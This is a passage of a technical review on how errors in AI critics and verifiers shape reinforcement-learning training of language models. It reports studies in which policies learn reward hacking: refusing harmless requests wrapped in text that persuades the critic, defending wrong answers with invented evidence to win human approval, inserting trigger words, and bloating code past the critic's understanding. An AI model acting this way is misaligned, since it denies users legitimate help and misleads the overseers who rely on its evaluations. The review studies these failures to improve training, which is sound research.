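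When scored from 1 to 7 without the rubric, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. They also became 2.8 times as long. Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the rubrics reward. About 90% of the total weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should contain is fairly easy, but nobody can list every way it might mislead. The evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since the researchers didn't train a policy with rebalanced rubrics.

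The preference for the untrained model also depends on the instructions. The panel had no question-specific rubrics, but the researchers told it to consider conciseness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. That standard is reasonable but not neutral. The same trained policy had improved when scored with HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, though these give about three quarters of their weight to including content.

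So the policy got better by one plausible standard and worse by another, and further AI verdicts can't establish which standard matters more to patients. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also found a decline by physicians' criteria, but attributes it to adding up the points and considers the medical criteria sound. The disagreement affects what developers should do. If important criteria are missing, people have to find and add them, but if the problem is adding up the points, the existing criteria may be enough once points on other criteria can't make up for failing the essential ones.

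### A policy that also fooled the evaluator

If rubrics leave too much out, developers could let a strong critic score the whole answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how such critics perform in training. GPT-OSS-120B stood in for human judgement, scoring answers from 0 to 9. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores and then served as critics for several policies. Some critics gave a score directly, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's.

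With critics that scored answers directly, the policies' rewards approached the maximum, but GPT-OSS-120B's scores for their answers eventually fell. The drop in the stronger evaluator's scores revealed ordinary reward hacking. With reasoning critics, GPT-OSS-120B's scores rose too, most steeply after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so every available measure indicated that the training had worked.

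The researchers then read roughly 100 answers from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B. It had learned to consistently refuse harmless requests, such as one for a short essay on good habits, and to surround the refusal with text that persuaded the critic it was appropriate. The researchers rewrote the instructions for the critic, GPT-OSS-120B, several times to target this behaviour, but it still gave such answers high scores.

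The answers also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had taken no part in the experiment. It preferred them to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark. This placed a policy with 8 billion weights above Gemini 2.5. Policies based on two other models did not do as well on the benchmark, so the result may depend on the starting model. The reasoning critics had also learned from the evaluator's reasoning, so they probably share some of its weaknesses.

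Ordinary tests of the critics did not predict the reward hacking that resulted from training with them. On a measure where 100 means full agreement with GPT-OSS-120B, a reasoning critic scored 89.3, and a critic that assigned scores directly with the help of rubrics scored 89.7. The evaluator detected the reward hacking that resulted from training with the direct-scoring critic, but rewarded the hacking that resulted from training with the reasoning critic. A person can tell from just a few of the refusals that the policy has stopped doing its task.

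### People can be misled too

Human judgement has weaknesses of its own, and a policy might learn to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is designed to match human verdicts. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could compare what people approved with what was correct. In one, the model answered questions about long texts from the QuALITY reading test, and in the other it wrote programs. People had three minutes to judge an answer about a text and ten minutes to judge a program.

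After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, although the answers were barely more likely to be correct. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. On programs, it rose by 18.3 points. Some answers defended a wrong choice with invented or selective evidence, and some programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that people tried.

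These numbers are now in serious doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. That incentive follows from the reward, but the size of its effect in normal training is an open question.

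In another measurement by Wen and colleagues, two people's verdicts on the same programs had a correlation of 0.63. People's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with a crude reward that checked only the two easiest tests, but only 0.49 with actual correctness. A critic validated against hurried people can therefore agree with them nearly as well as they agree with each other and still judge correctness poorly. This would be much harder to notice on an essay or a medical answer, where no test suite exists.

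But the answer key for the reading questions also came from people. Three to five readers studied each text without a time limit, and their combined verdict determined the correct answer. The experiment compares quick individual judgements with slow collective ones, so it supports improving human judgement more than doing without it.

### AI critiques as help for reviewers

A critic can also help people judge instead of replacing them. In 2024, OpenAI tested this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to write critiques of code. People who worked with CriticGPT wrote more complete critiques than people who worked alone, and they reported fewer imaginary bugs than the model did by itself. The model pointed out errors that people had missed, and people discarded some of its false alarms. Code suits this approach, however, because a reviewer can run the program to check whether a reported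 bug is real.

A more recent test took place in scientific peer review, where such checks are rarely possible. Ho and colleagues cite a randomised study of 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025 as evidence that feedback from a language model can make human reviews clearer and more useful to authors. This doesn't show that AI feedback helps reviewers recognise unsound research, because a clearer review can still reach the wrong verdict. The false positive rates on research proposals are a reason for caution, since a reviewer who relies on a lenient critic may become more lenient too.

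### Would better critics make people unnecessary?

There is good evidence that better critics reduce the need for people. The strong critic in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment kept wrong credits at a steady level throughout training, and it agreed with medical experts about as well as the much larger panel models did. When a criterion is clear, such as whether an answer mentions an ambulance, having a person check every verdict may add little. Gupta and Joshi report much larger differences between critics on difficult criteria. On the harder half of a set of disputed rubric items, the average of a critic's accuracy on passes and its accuracy on failures ranged from 56% to 85% across 18 critics, where guessing would give 50%.

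Even strong critics may become less reliable when a policy is optimised to please them. The panel recognised without a rubric that the trained policy's answers had become bloated and less accurate, so one could argue that its overall verdict could replace the rubric as the reward. But those answers had not been optimised for the panel's approval. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, optimisation against critics that imitated a strong evaluator produced answers that the evaluator itself misjudged. A stronger critic might have judged those answers correctly, but developers would still need some way to find out whether the policy had learned another way to mislead it.

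Progress also becomes harder to measure once a critic agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, because a higher score against the same labels may only mean that it has learned those labellers' habits. To show that it has become better than an ordinary reviewer, researchers need a more careful standard, such as the judgement of several experts with enough time or, for a research plan, the results of the experiments. For advice and medical answers, the standard also includes what the people receiving them want, such as whether a patient prefers two sentences or a full page. A critic can learn to predict these preferences, but only the patients can confirm its predictions.

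## How does a critic's error change what the model learns?

A critic's wrong verdict on a benchmark lowers its score by one point, but in training it also changes the policy, which then writes the next answers for the critic to judge. The harm depends less on how often the critic errs than on whether its errors follow a pattern that the policy can reproduce.

### How J scales the learning signal

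In the simplest case, the critic's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. It might accept 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, whatever they contain. Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As Cai and colleagues show, the average reward is then

expected reward = false positive rate + J · c

A wrong answer earns 0.3 on average, and a correct one earns 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

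GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If a share p of the answers is correct, that average is the false positive rate plus J · p, where J is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. The subtraction cancels the false positive rate and leaves a correct answer with J · (1 − p) on average and a wrong one with −J · p. For a policy that is right 40% of the time and a critic with J = 0.6, these values are +0.36 and −0.24, compared with +0.60 and −0.40 under a perfect checker. The critic therefore pushes the policy in the same direction as a perfect checker would, but 60% as strongly.

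GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which the critic's errors change too. In a large group, the expected scores of correct and wrong answers therefore differ by J ÷ σ. In the example, this difference is 1.20 with the critic and 2.04 with the perfect checker, so the critic's is still about 60% as large. On a hard question that the policy gets right 2% of the time, the difference is 1.3 with the critic and 7.1 with the perfect checker, so the critic's is only 18% as large. The critic accepts many wrong answers along with the rare correct one, so the correct one stands out less.

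### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens to accuracy over many small training steps. In their simplest model, with learning rate η,

rate of change of p = η · (J ÷ σ) · p² · (1 − p)²

Every factor except J is positive or zero, so the sign of J determines whether accuracy rises or falls. If J is above zero, accuracy rises towards 100%. If J is zero, accuracy drifts with chance differences between samples but does not change systematically. If J is below zero, the critic is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one, and accuracy falls towards zero. Learning is slow when the policy almost always fails or almost always succeeds.

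In this model, a critic with a positive J changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up. With a J of 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.

Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and deliberately falsifying the test results at random. The model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. After 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs, it solved the following shares:

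| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction changed close to J = 0, as predicted. Accuracy was still rising when the experiment ended, so the results don't show that the noisy runs would eventually have caught up.

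Of the two critics with a J of 0.3, the one with false positives did more damage than the one with false negatives. The division by σ explains this better than Rad and colleagues' analysis of the last phase of training. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, J ÷ σ is 1.56 for the critic that rejects too much and 0.68 for the one that accepts too much. By the same formula, the order reverses once the policy is right more than half of the time. Rad and colleagues see the result as support for their analysis, but that analysis predicts faster progress for the critic without false negatives, which did worse here.

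These results assume that the critic's errors are independent of everything except correctness, that each training step is small, and that there is no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The analysis also treats each question separately, whereas a real policy uses the same weights for all questions. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), this sharing can both suppress and amplify reward hacking.

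With a penalty for moving away from the reference model, the critic's errors do affect the final result. Accuracy settles where the reward and the penalty balance. If J is positive, that is somewhere between the reference model's accuracy and 100%, and closer to the reference model's when the signal is weaker. If J is negative, accuracy ends up below the reference model's, so the critic makes the model worse, although the penalty can prevent a total collapse.

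### A phrase that wins approval

The formula for the expected reward fails when a critic's errors depend on what an answer contains. Suppose the critic with a J of 0.6 accepts 95% of answers that include a certain phrase, whether they are right or wrong, so J is zero among those answers. The policy is right 40% of the time, with or without the phrase, and the phrase initially appears by chance in 1% of its answers. The table shows the average reward and how far the reward for each type of answer is above or below that average, before GRPO divides by σ.

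| Answers with the phrase | Average reward | Any answer with the phrase | Correct answer without it | Wrong answer without it | J over all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.544 | +0.406 | +0.356 | −0.244 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 0.745 | +0.205 | +0.155 | −0.445 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.909 | +0.041 | −0.009 | −0.609 | 0.06 |

From the beginning, a wrong answer with the phrase scores higher than a correct answer without it, so training makes the phrase more common. Once about 88% of answers contain the phrase, even a correct answer scores below average if it lacks it. When every answer contains the phrase, the critic rejects 5% of them at random, so training no longer rewards correctness.

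A developer who measured the critic at the start would have found a J of 0.59 and expected steady learning. During training, they would have seen the reward rise from 0.54 to 0.95, even though accuracy stays at 40% throughout in this simplified case. In practice, accuracy may rise for a while before the phrase spreads to most answers, or fall if the phrase tends to come with worse answers.

### Random errors mostly slow learning

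An error is random if it depends only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were right. When half of the rewards were reversed, J was zero and the model didn't learn. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. The theory doesn't explain this collapse, because J was 0.4 and the theory predicts slower learning at that value.

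Other models may tolerate a critic's errors less well than the Qwen result suggests. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Random rewards have a J of zero, so a model should learn nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little from them or got worse. Researchers disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model may have seen the benchmark before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 54.6% of the problems word for word, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. On a benchmark the Qwen model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

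The distribution of random errors within a group of answers also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and measured the average share of tests that its programs passed. When they reversed the test results of an entire group of answers with a probability of up to 20%, the score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached with correct results. It fell by two points at 30% and dropped sharply from 40%. The estimates are imprecise, and the data at 20% are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points.

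Reversing every verdict in a group changes the sign of every score in it. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the correct one. Errors on individual answers disturb the scores more. In a group of eight wrong answers, a perfect checker gives every answer a score of zero. If the checker mistakenly accepts one, that answer scores +2.65, which is more than the +1.73 a correct answer gets when two of the eight are correct. Over many groups these false pushes largely cancel because they fall on different wrong answers, but they make each training step less reliable. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the verdicts on individual answers with a probability of 10%, the model's best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups and 0.900 without errors. Most of these comparisons rest on one or two runs.

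Some experiments with random errors found larger losses. Gupta and Joshi cite losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points in experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues. Those experiments used a penalty for moving away from the reference model, a fixed amount of training, and no limit on how far a probability could shift. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the loss may come from the training method.

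An AI critic's errors are rarely this random. Plesner and colleagues also had AI models predict whether a program would pass each test, without running it, and used the predictions as the reward. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a critic of 30 billion weights and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. Each result comes from a single run, and the two critics differed in the number and pattern of their errors.

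### Errors that the policy can exploit

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied the pattern of errors separately from their number. They used sums of decimal numbers, which a program can check exactly, and added one faulty rule at a time to the checker. One rule accepted every answer that contained the word "Certainly". They trained two models for 500 steps and measured how often each got the sum right.

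| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts results within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Both word rules accept wrong answers because of an irrelevant word, but training with one made the models much better, while training with the other made them nearly useless.

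When the word "Certainly" earned the full reward, the models put it in front of otherwise normal calculations. Soon every answer received the full reward, so the models had nothing left to learn from and their accuracy stopped rising. When "python" earned the full reward, the models began to write program code and, since they couldn't run it, make up the number it would print. They lost the habit of calculating step by step.

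Egashira and colleagues explain the difference using the *conditional advantage* of a trigger, which is the average score that answers containing it would receive from a perfect checker. In the group of eight answers from the GRPO example, a correct answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If three answers contain the trigger and one of them is correct, its conditional advantage is (1.73 − 0.58 − 0.58) ÷ 3 = +0.19. This is positive because a third of the answers with the trigger are correct, compared with a quarter of all answers.

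To test this explanation, the researchers made the checker accept various three-word phrases that already appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers, and trained a separate model for each phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

| Phrase | Answers containing it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
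| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The first two phrases are part of normal working, so rewarding them did limited harm. The last two were associated with wrong answers, but only the more common one ruined the model, which came to repeat the instructions instead of solving the problem. The rarer one disappeared because correct answers, which seldom contained it, also earned the full reward and spread faster.

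The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger works. When "python" got wrong answers approved only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models didn't exploit it, and training went almost as well as with a perfect checker. This is likely because a wrong answer with the trigger then receives an average reward of only about 0.5, so trying to solve the sum gets a higher reward once the model gets most sums right.

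The error rate at the start doesn't predict these outcomes. One checker accepted results that were slightly too high or slightly too low. Another accepted errors in only one direction, so it accepted fewer wrong answers. The second checker did more damage, apparently because it taught the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate. J would also have ranked the two checkers in the wrong order.

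Systematic false negatives were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, its false negative rate was close to 100% at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved normally. A policy can often find another way to present a correct answer, but if the checker rejected every answer in an entire subject, the policy would learn nothing in that subject.

These faults were artificial and the task was simple, though the same pattern appeared in a model with 32 billion weights. Real weaknesses in AI critics produce similar results. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase that the critic accepted as a solution. In another experiment, five of ten runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty answers. *Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent learned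 during training to fill its output with ever more complicated code, until the AI critic could no longer follow it and accepted wrong results. Adding a check of the output's style stopped this. The sudden rise in LongCat-Flash-Prover's accepted proofs was the same kind of failure, but with a mechanical checker.

Whether a policy finds a critic's weakness depends on what the policy already tends to write. One model in Egashira and colleagues' study never used the word "python", so the faulty rule had no effect on it. Gupta and Joshi report that policies began to exploit six of eight biases built into AI critics after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. Training a model on examples of reward hacking beforehand can make it more likely to find a weakness. Six models were first trained on solutions, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking, and two of them began to hack within 100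 steps of reinforcement learning.

### How reward and quality come apart

Researchers had measured this effect before reinforcement learning with checkers became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They then optimised answers for a smaller model's reward and tracked the large model's score. The smaller model's reward kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

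They described the curves by the distance d between the optimised policy and the original one, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For the large model's score, relative to its starting value, they found

choosing the best of n answers: quality = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: quality = d · (α − β · log d)

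Here α measures how much the first steps help, and β measures how quickly further optimisation does harm. Both depend on the small reward model and the method, and researchers have to estimate them from experiments. If α were 1 and β were 0.25 in the first formula, quality would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers, and choosing the best of a thousand would give a worse result. Larger reward models and more training data led to less overoptimisation.

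The formulas describe a smooth decline for a given reward model, but they don't account for the kind of error that causes it. Egashira and colleagues' experiments do, and they show why one faulty rule only stops progress while another, equally simple one destroys the model's ability. *Wrong the Same Way* reports a related result, that two corrections to a checker led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart even though they removed the same number of errors.

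More recent experiments also show that a good critic can delay the decline until after training ends. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study of medical rubrics, the policy's score on the outside test clearly declined only with the weak critic. Before training, that critic had agreed with the reference panel on 76% to 82% of verdicts, and the strong one on 92%. Gupta and Joshi cite similar figures from another study, in which critics that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse and those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But accuracy is only a rough guide. Gupta and Joshi also mention a critic that was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a benchmark but improved the trained policy by just 0.8 points.

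Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a second judge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that nobody can find it without one. Given the same verdicts, a training run would leave the same record of questions, answers, verdicts and weight changes whether all the accepted answers were correct or many were wrong, so no program that analyses only this record can tell the two cases apart. The argument doesn't apply to a person who reads some of the answers, because that person brings in new information about whether they are correct.

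### Errors tied to a single question

Some errors are systematic but give the policy no general way to exploit them. If the tests for one programming task miss a certain bug, a program with that bug passes every time, but only on that task.

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, tested how much harm weak tests do by training the same small coding model on 250 Python tasks with two different reward setups, five runs each. One setup rewarded programs that passed the original tests, about three per task, and the other rewarded programs that passed a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points. But on new tasks, the models from the two setups differed by only 0.20 points, and the data made a difference above 0.75 points unlikely.

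Of 2,821 programs that the original tests accepted and so rewarded, but the larger set rejected, about 48% were verifiably wrong. The share of these rewarded errors didn't grow during training. The untrained model had already made the same mistakes, and the policy kept some of them. Zhang found no growth in two other model families either, but all the models had 1 to 1.5 billion weights and the main runs lasted 400 steps. A stronger model might find a pattern in the tests' gaps that these models missed.

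Errors of this type do more harm when they match the mistakes a model tends to make. Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang replaced correct entries in an answer key with wrong answers the model itself had given. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the entries were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong. When given several attempts at each problem, the model also solved fewer problems after training than before.

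J can be negative on a single question even if it is close to 1 on average over the whole dataset. Suppose a policy gives the correct answer in 40% of its samples, a particular wrong answer in 30%, and various other wrong answers in the rest. If the answer key lists that particular wrong answer as correct, the checker accepts none of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones. J is therefore −0.5 on this question, and each round of training makes that wrong answer more likely. A majority-vote reward has the same problem whenever the most common answer is wrong.

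Given this, a loss of 9.8 points with an entirely wrong key is surprisingly small. The loss was small partly because some of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. The errors also varied from question to question, so the model couldn't learn one mistake that would have ruined all its answers.

### "Good enough" and "destructive"

Plesner and colleagues called an imperfect verifier good enough, but Zhu and Kang titled their paper *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Gupta and Joshi point out that the two studies concern different kinds of error, so both can be right.

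Suppose a policy meets each question ten times during training. If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, it pushes the policy in the right direction eight times on a typical question and in the wrong direction twice, so the errors cancel out. If instead the answer key is wrong for 20% of the questions, the error rate is the same, but on those questions the checker pushes the policy in the wrong direction all ten times, towards an answer that it may already favour.

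Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time the policy attempted a question, and they note that their experiments don't cover a checker's permanent blind spots. They also say their results don't establish a general limit below which errors are harmless. A critic swayed by confident wording or familiar phrasing makes the same mistake every time and on many questions. Even if its error rate is no higher than the 20% that Qwen3 8B tolerated, the model's tolerance for random errors is no reason to expect training against that critic to succeed.

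## What happens when the model's own verdict is the only reward?

When a model supplies its own reward, training has no independent source of correct answers, whereas even an answer key with mistakes provides many. How well the training works therefore depends on how often the model is right when it is confident, and on how long training continues.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The simplest loop of this kind rewards the model for agreeing with itself. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used a majority-vote reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and every solution that reached the most common answer for its problem earned a reward of 1. A reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO then updated the model, and the updated model's majority answers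 became the labels for the next 16 problems, so the labels changed as the model did.

The researchers ran this loop on three sets of problems and compared it with training on the true answers. They measured accuracy on separate problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and a related competition. With 12,000 MATH problems or 919 older AIME problems as training data, majority voting reached about the same best accuracy as training on the true answers. On the third set, DAPO, which contains 17,398 harder competition problems, the two methods improved together at first. Accuracy under majority voting then peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and collapsed, while accuracy under the true answers kept improving. At its peak on each training set, the majority-vote model was about twice as accurate as the untrained one.

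Researchers could not have predicted the collapse from the reward, which jumped just as accuracy fell. At the same time, the policy moved sharply away from the original model. Its outputs became nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the question. The same thing happened on MATH when training went through the problems more than twice.

### Why one answer for everything earns the most

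The average majority-vote reward on a question is the share of samples that give the most common answer. If a policy solves a problem in 40% of its samples and gives no other answer as often, its average reward is 0.40. The reward rises to 1 if the policy learns to give the same answer every time, whether that answer is right or wrong. A policy that answers "7" to everything therefore earns the maximum reward on every question, including questions it has never seen, without doing any mathematics.

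Shafayat and colleagues suspect that the size and difficulty of the training set determine whether the policy reaches this state. Learning to solve hard problems increases agreement slowly. If new problems keep arriving, a habit that produces agreement on all of them earns a reward at every step. On a small set, the policy soon gives the same answer every time it sees a given question. All scores are then zero, so learning stops before such a habit can develop. When the researchers trained a model on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it settled on a consistent answer to almost every problem and its accuracy stayed high.

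Another of their experiments supports this explanation. When they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, the collapse came much later, and the policy became about as accurate as one trained on the true answers to the whole set. They could pick the easy problems without an answer key by choosing those with the largest majorities. However, all of these experiments used a single model.

Gupta and Joshi report that He and colleagues saw the same collapse. On a full-sized training set, every reward that came from the model itself eventually led to it, by roughly step 1,000 even in the most stable settings. In one majority-vote run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

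### When most labels are wrong but most rewards are right

In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on a test's questions, without their answers, before researchers measure its accuracy on that test. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took a majority vote over 64 of the model's answers to each question, then used 32 of those answers for training. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. But the Qwen model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

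According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the majority labels were correct at the start of this training, but 92% of the rewards were. The rewards can be more accurate than the labels because each question has one label but many rewards. Suppose a policy gives 100 answers to a question. Ten agree on a wrong number, three are correct, and the other 87 are scattered over many wrong numbers. The majority label is wrong, but the 87 scattered answers still correctly receive a reward of 0. Only 13 rewards are wrong, because the ten matching answers are rewarded and the three correct ones are not.

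This example is close to the actual average. Rewards were wrong only on questions with a wrong label. If each question had equal weight, about 13% of the rewards on those questions must have been wrong (0.08 ÷ 0.63).

Even so, the training signal in the example favors a wrong answer over the correct one. GRPO gives the ten answers that share the wrong number a score of +3.0 and all the others, including the three correct ones, −0.33. The critic's discrimination (J) on this question is −0.10, although 87% of its verdicts are right. Any useful learning has to come from the questions with correct labels. It can carry over to the other questions because the same weights answer all of them, but the figures of 37% and 92% don't show how much carries over.

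The 92% figure also applies only to the start of training. If the wrong number in the example grows from 10% to 60% of the answers and the correct answer disappears, 60% of the rewards are wrong.

### How confident mistakes confirm themselves

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, analyse this process in general. When the majority answer is right, a majority vote makes no errors. When it is wrong,

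share of wrong rewards = share of the majority answer + share of the correct answer

The more confident the policy is in a mistake, the more undeserved rewards it receives, and each update makes it more confident. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from round to round.

Tan and colleagues separately tested the effects of three properties of such rewards: the number of errors, how closely the rewards follow the policy's own opinion, and whether the errors mostly favour wrong answers or penalise correct ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on generated arithmetic problems, adding controlled errors to true rewards. More errors slowed learning and eventually caused a collapse. For the same amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward correct ones. Tying the rewards more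 closely to the policy's current majority answer helped when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong.

In experiments where the policy supplied its own reward, errors accumulated during training, and a growing share were of the more harmful kind, rewards for wrong answers. When the policy judged its answers as a critic, its rewards followed the majority less closely overall, but could still follow it closely on wrong answers.

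A softer version of the vote gives every answer a reward equal to its share of the samples. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer 45% of the time, the correct answer 30% of the time, and each of five other wrong answers 5% of the time. The GRPO scores are then:

| Answer | Only the majority earns a reward | Reward equals the answer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer, wrong | +1.11 | +0.90 |
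| Correct answer | −0.90 | −0.03 |
| Any other wrong answer | −0.90 | −1.59 |

The softer reward hardly penalises the correct answer, but the most common mistake still gets the highest score. Tan and colleagues therefore had several policies vote, so that one policy's confident mistake counts for less, and then merged them into a single model. Their method did 6.2% better than the best method they tested in which a single model supplied its own rewards, and 3.6% worse than training on true answers. The benefit depends on the policies making different mistakes.

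Drawing more samples makes a majority vote more reliable only when the policy's most likely answer is right. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes questions on which the policy's most likely answer is wrong from those on which a wrong answer wins a particular vote by chance. If a policy chooses between two answers and is right 55% of the time, a vote of nine samples picks the wrong answer 38% of the time, and a vote of 65 samples does so 21% of the time. If the policy is right 45% of the time, increasing the vote from nine samples to 65 raises the chance of a wrong label from 62% to 79%.

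### Problems lost behind a stable average

Average accuracy can hide much of this damage. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows individual problems through majority-vote training and finds that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. If a wrong answer overtakes it, every update makes the correct answer rarer. Once the correct answer no longer appears among the samples, training on that problem can't bring it back. Gupta and Joshi cite the combined result for three models, which lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned 0.7%, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

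An example with 100 problems shows how this is possible. Before training, a policy is right 80% of the time on 60 problems and 20% of the time on 22 others, where one wrong answer is more common than the right one. It never solves the remaining 18. Its average accuracy is 52.4%. Majority-vote training then raises its accuracy on the 60 problems to 95% and lowers it to zero on the 22. The average rises to 57%, but the number of problems the policy can solve falls from 82 to 60.

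The loss matters most to someone who can make several attempts and check each one, for instance by running a program. On one of the 22 problems, the chance that ten attempts would include a correct answer fell from 89% before training to zero afterwards.

The method in the extinction-window paper tracks how dominant the leading answer to each problem is and how often that answer has recently changed. Frequent changes indicate that answers are competing, and a developer can see them without an answer key. But if a wrong answer has led from the beginning, the lead never changes, so this measure doesn't reveal the error.

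### More convincing wrong answers

A critic that reads the answers can be used on more tasks than a majority vote, but it can be persuaded by how an answer is written. Zhou (2026) tested this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* with a "hidden anchor", an answer key that the critic never sees and that is not used in training.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then judged them without a reference solution. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones, trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and repeated the process once with the updated model. He ran the whole experiment three times. He also switched off the model's reasoning mode and required a fixed answer format, which kept its accuracy low and left many errors for the critic to catch.

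On the 1,319 test problems, the critic's pass rate rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The critic accepted 96.4% of correct answers and 65.1% of wrong ones at the start, which accounts for the first pass rate:

pass rate = accuracy × acceptance rate on correct answers + (1 − accuracy) × false positive rate

0.209 × 0.964 + 0.791 × 0.651 ≈ 0.716

Before any training, about 72% of the answers the critic approved were therefore wrong. In the run for which Zhou gives a breakdown, the false positive rate then rose to 90.6%, while the acceptance rate on correct answers hardly changed. J fell from 0.31 to 0.06.

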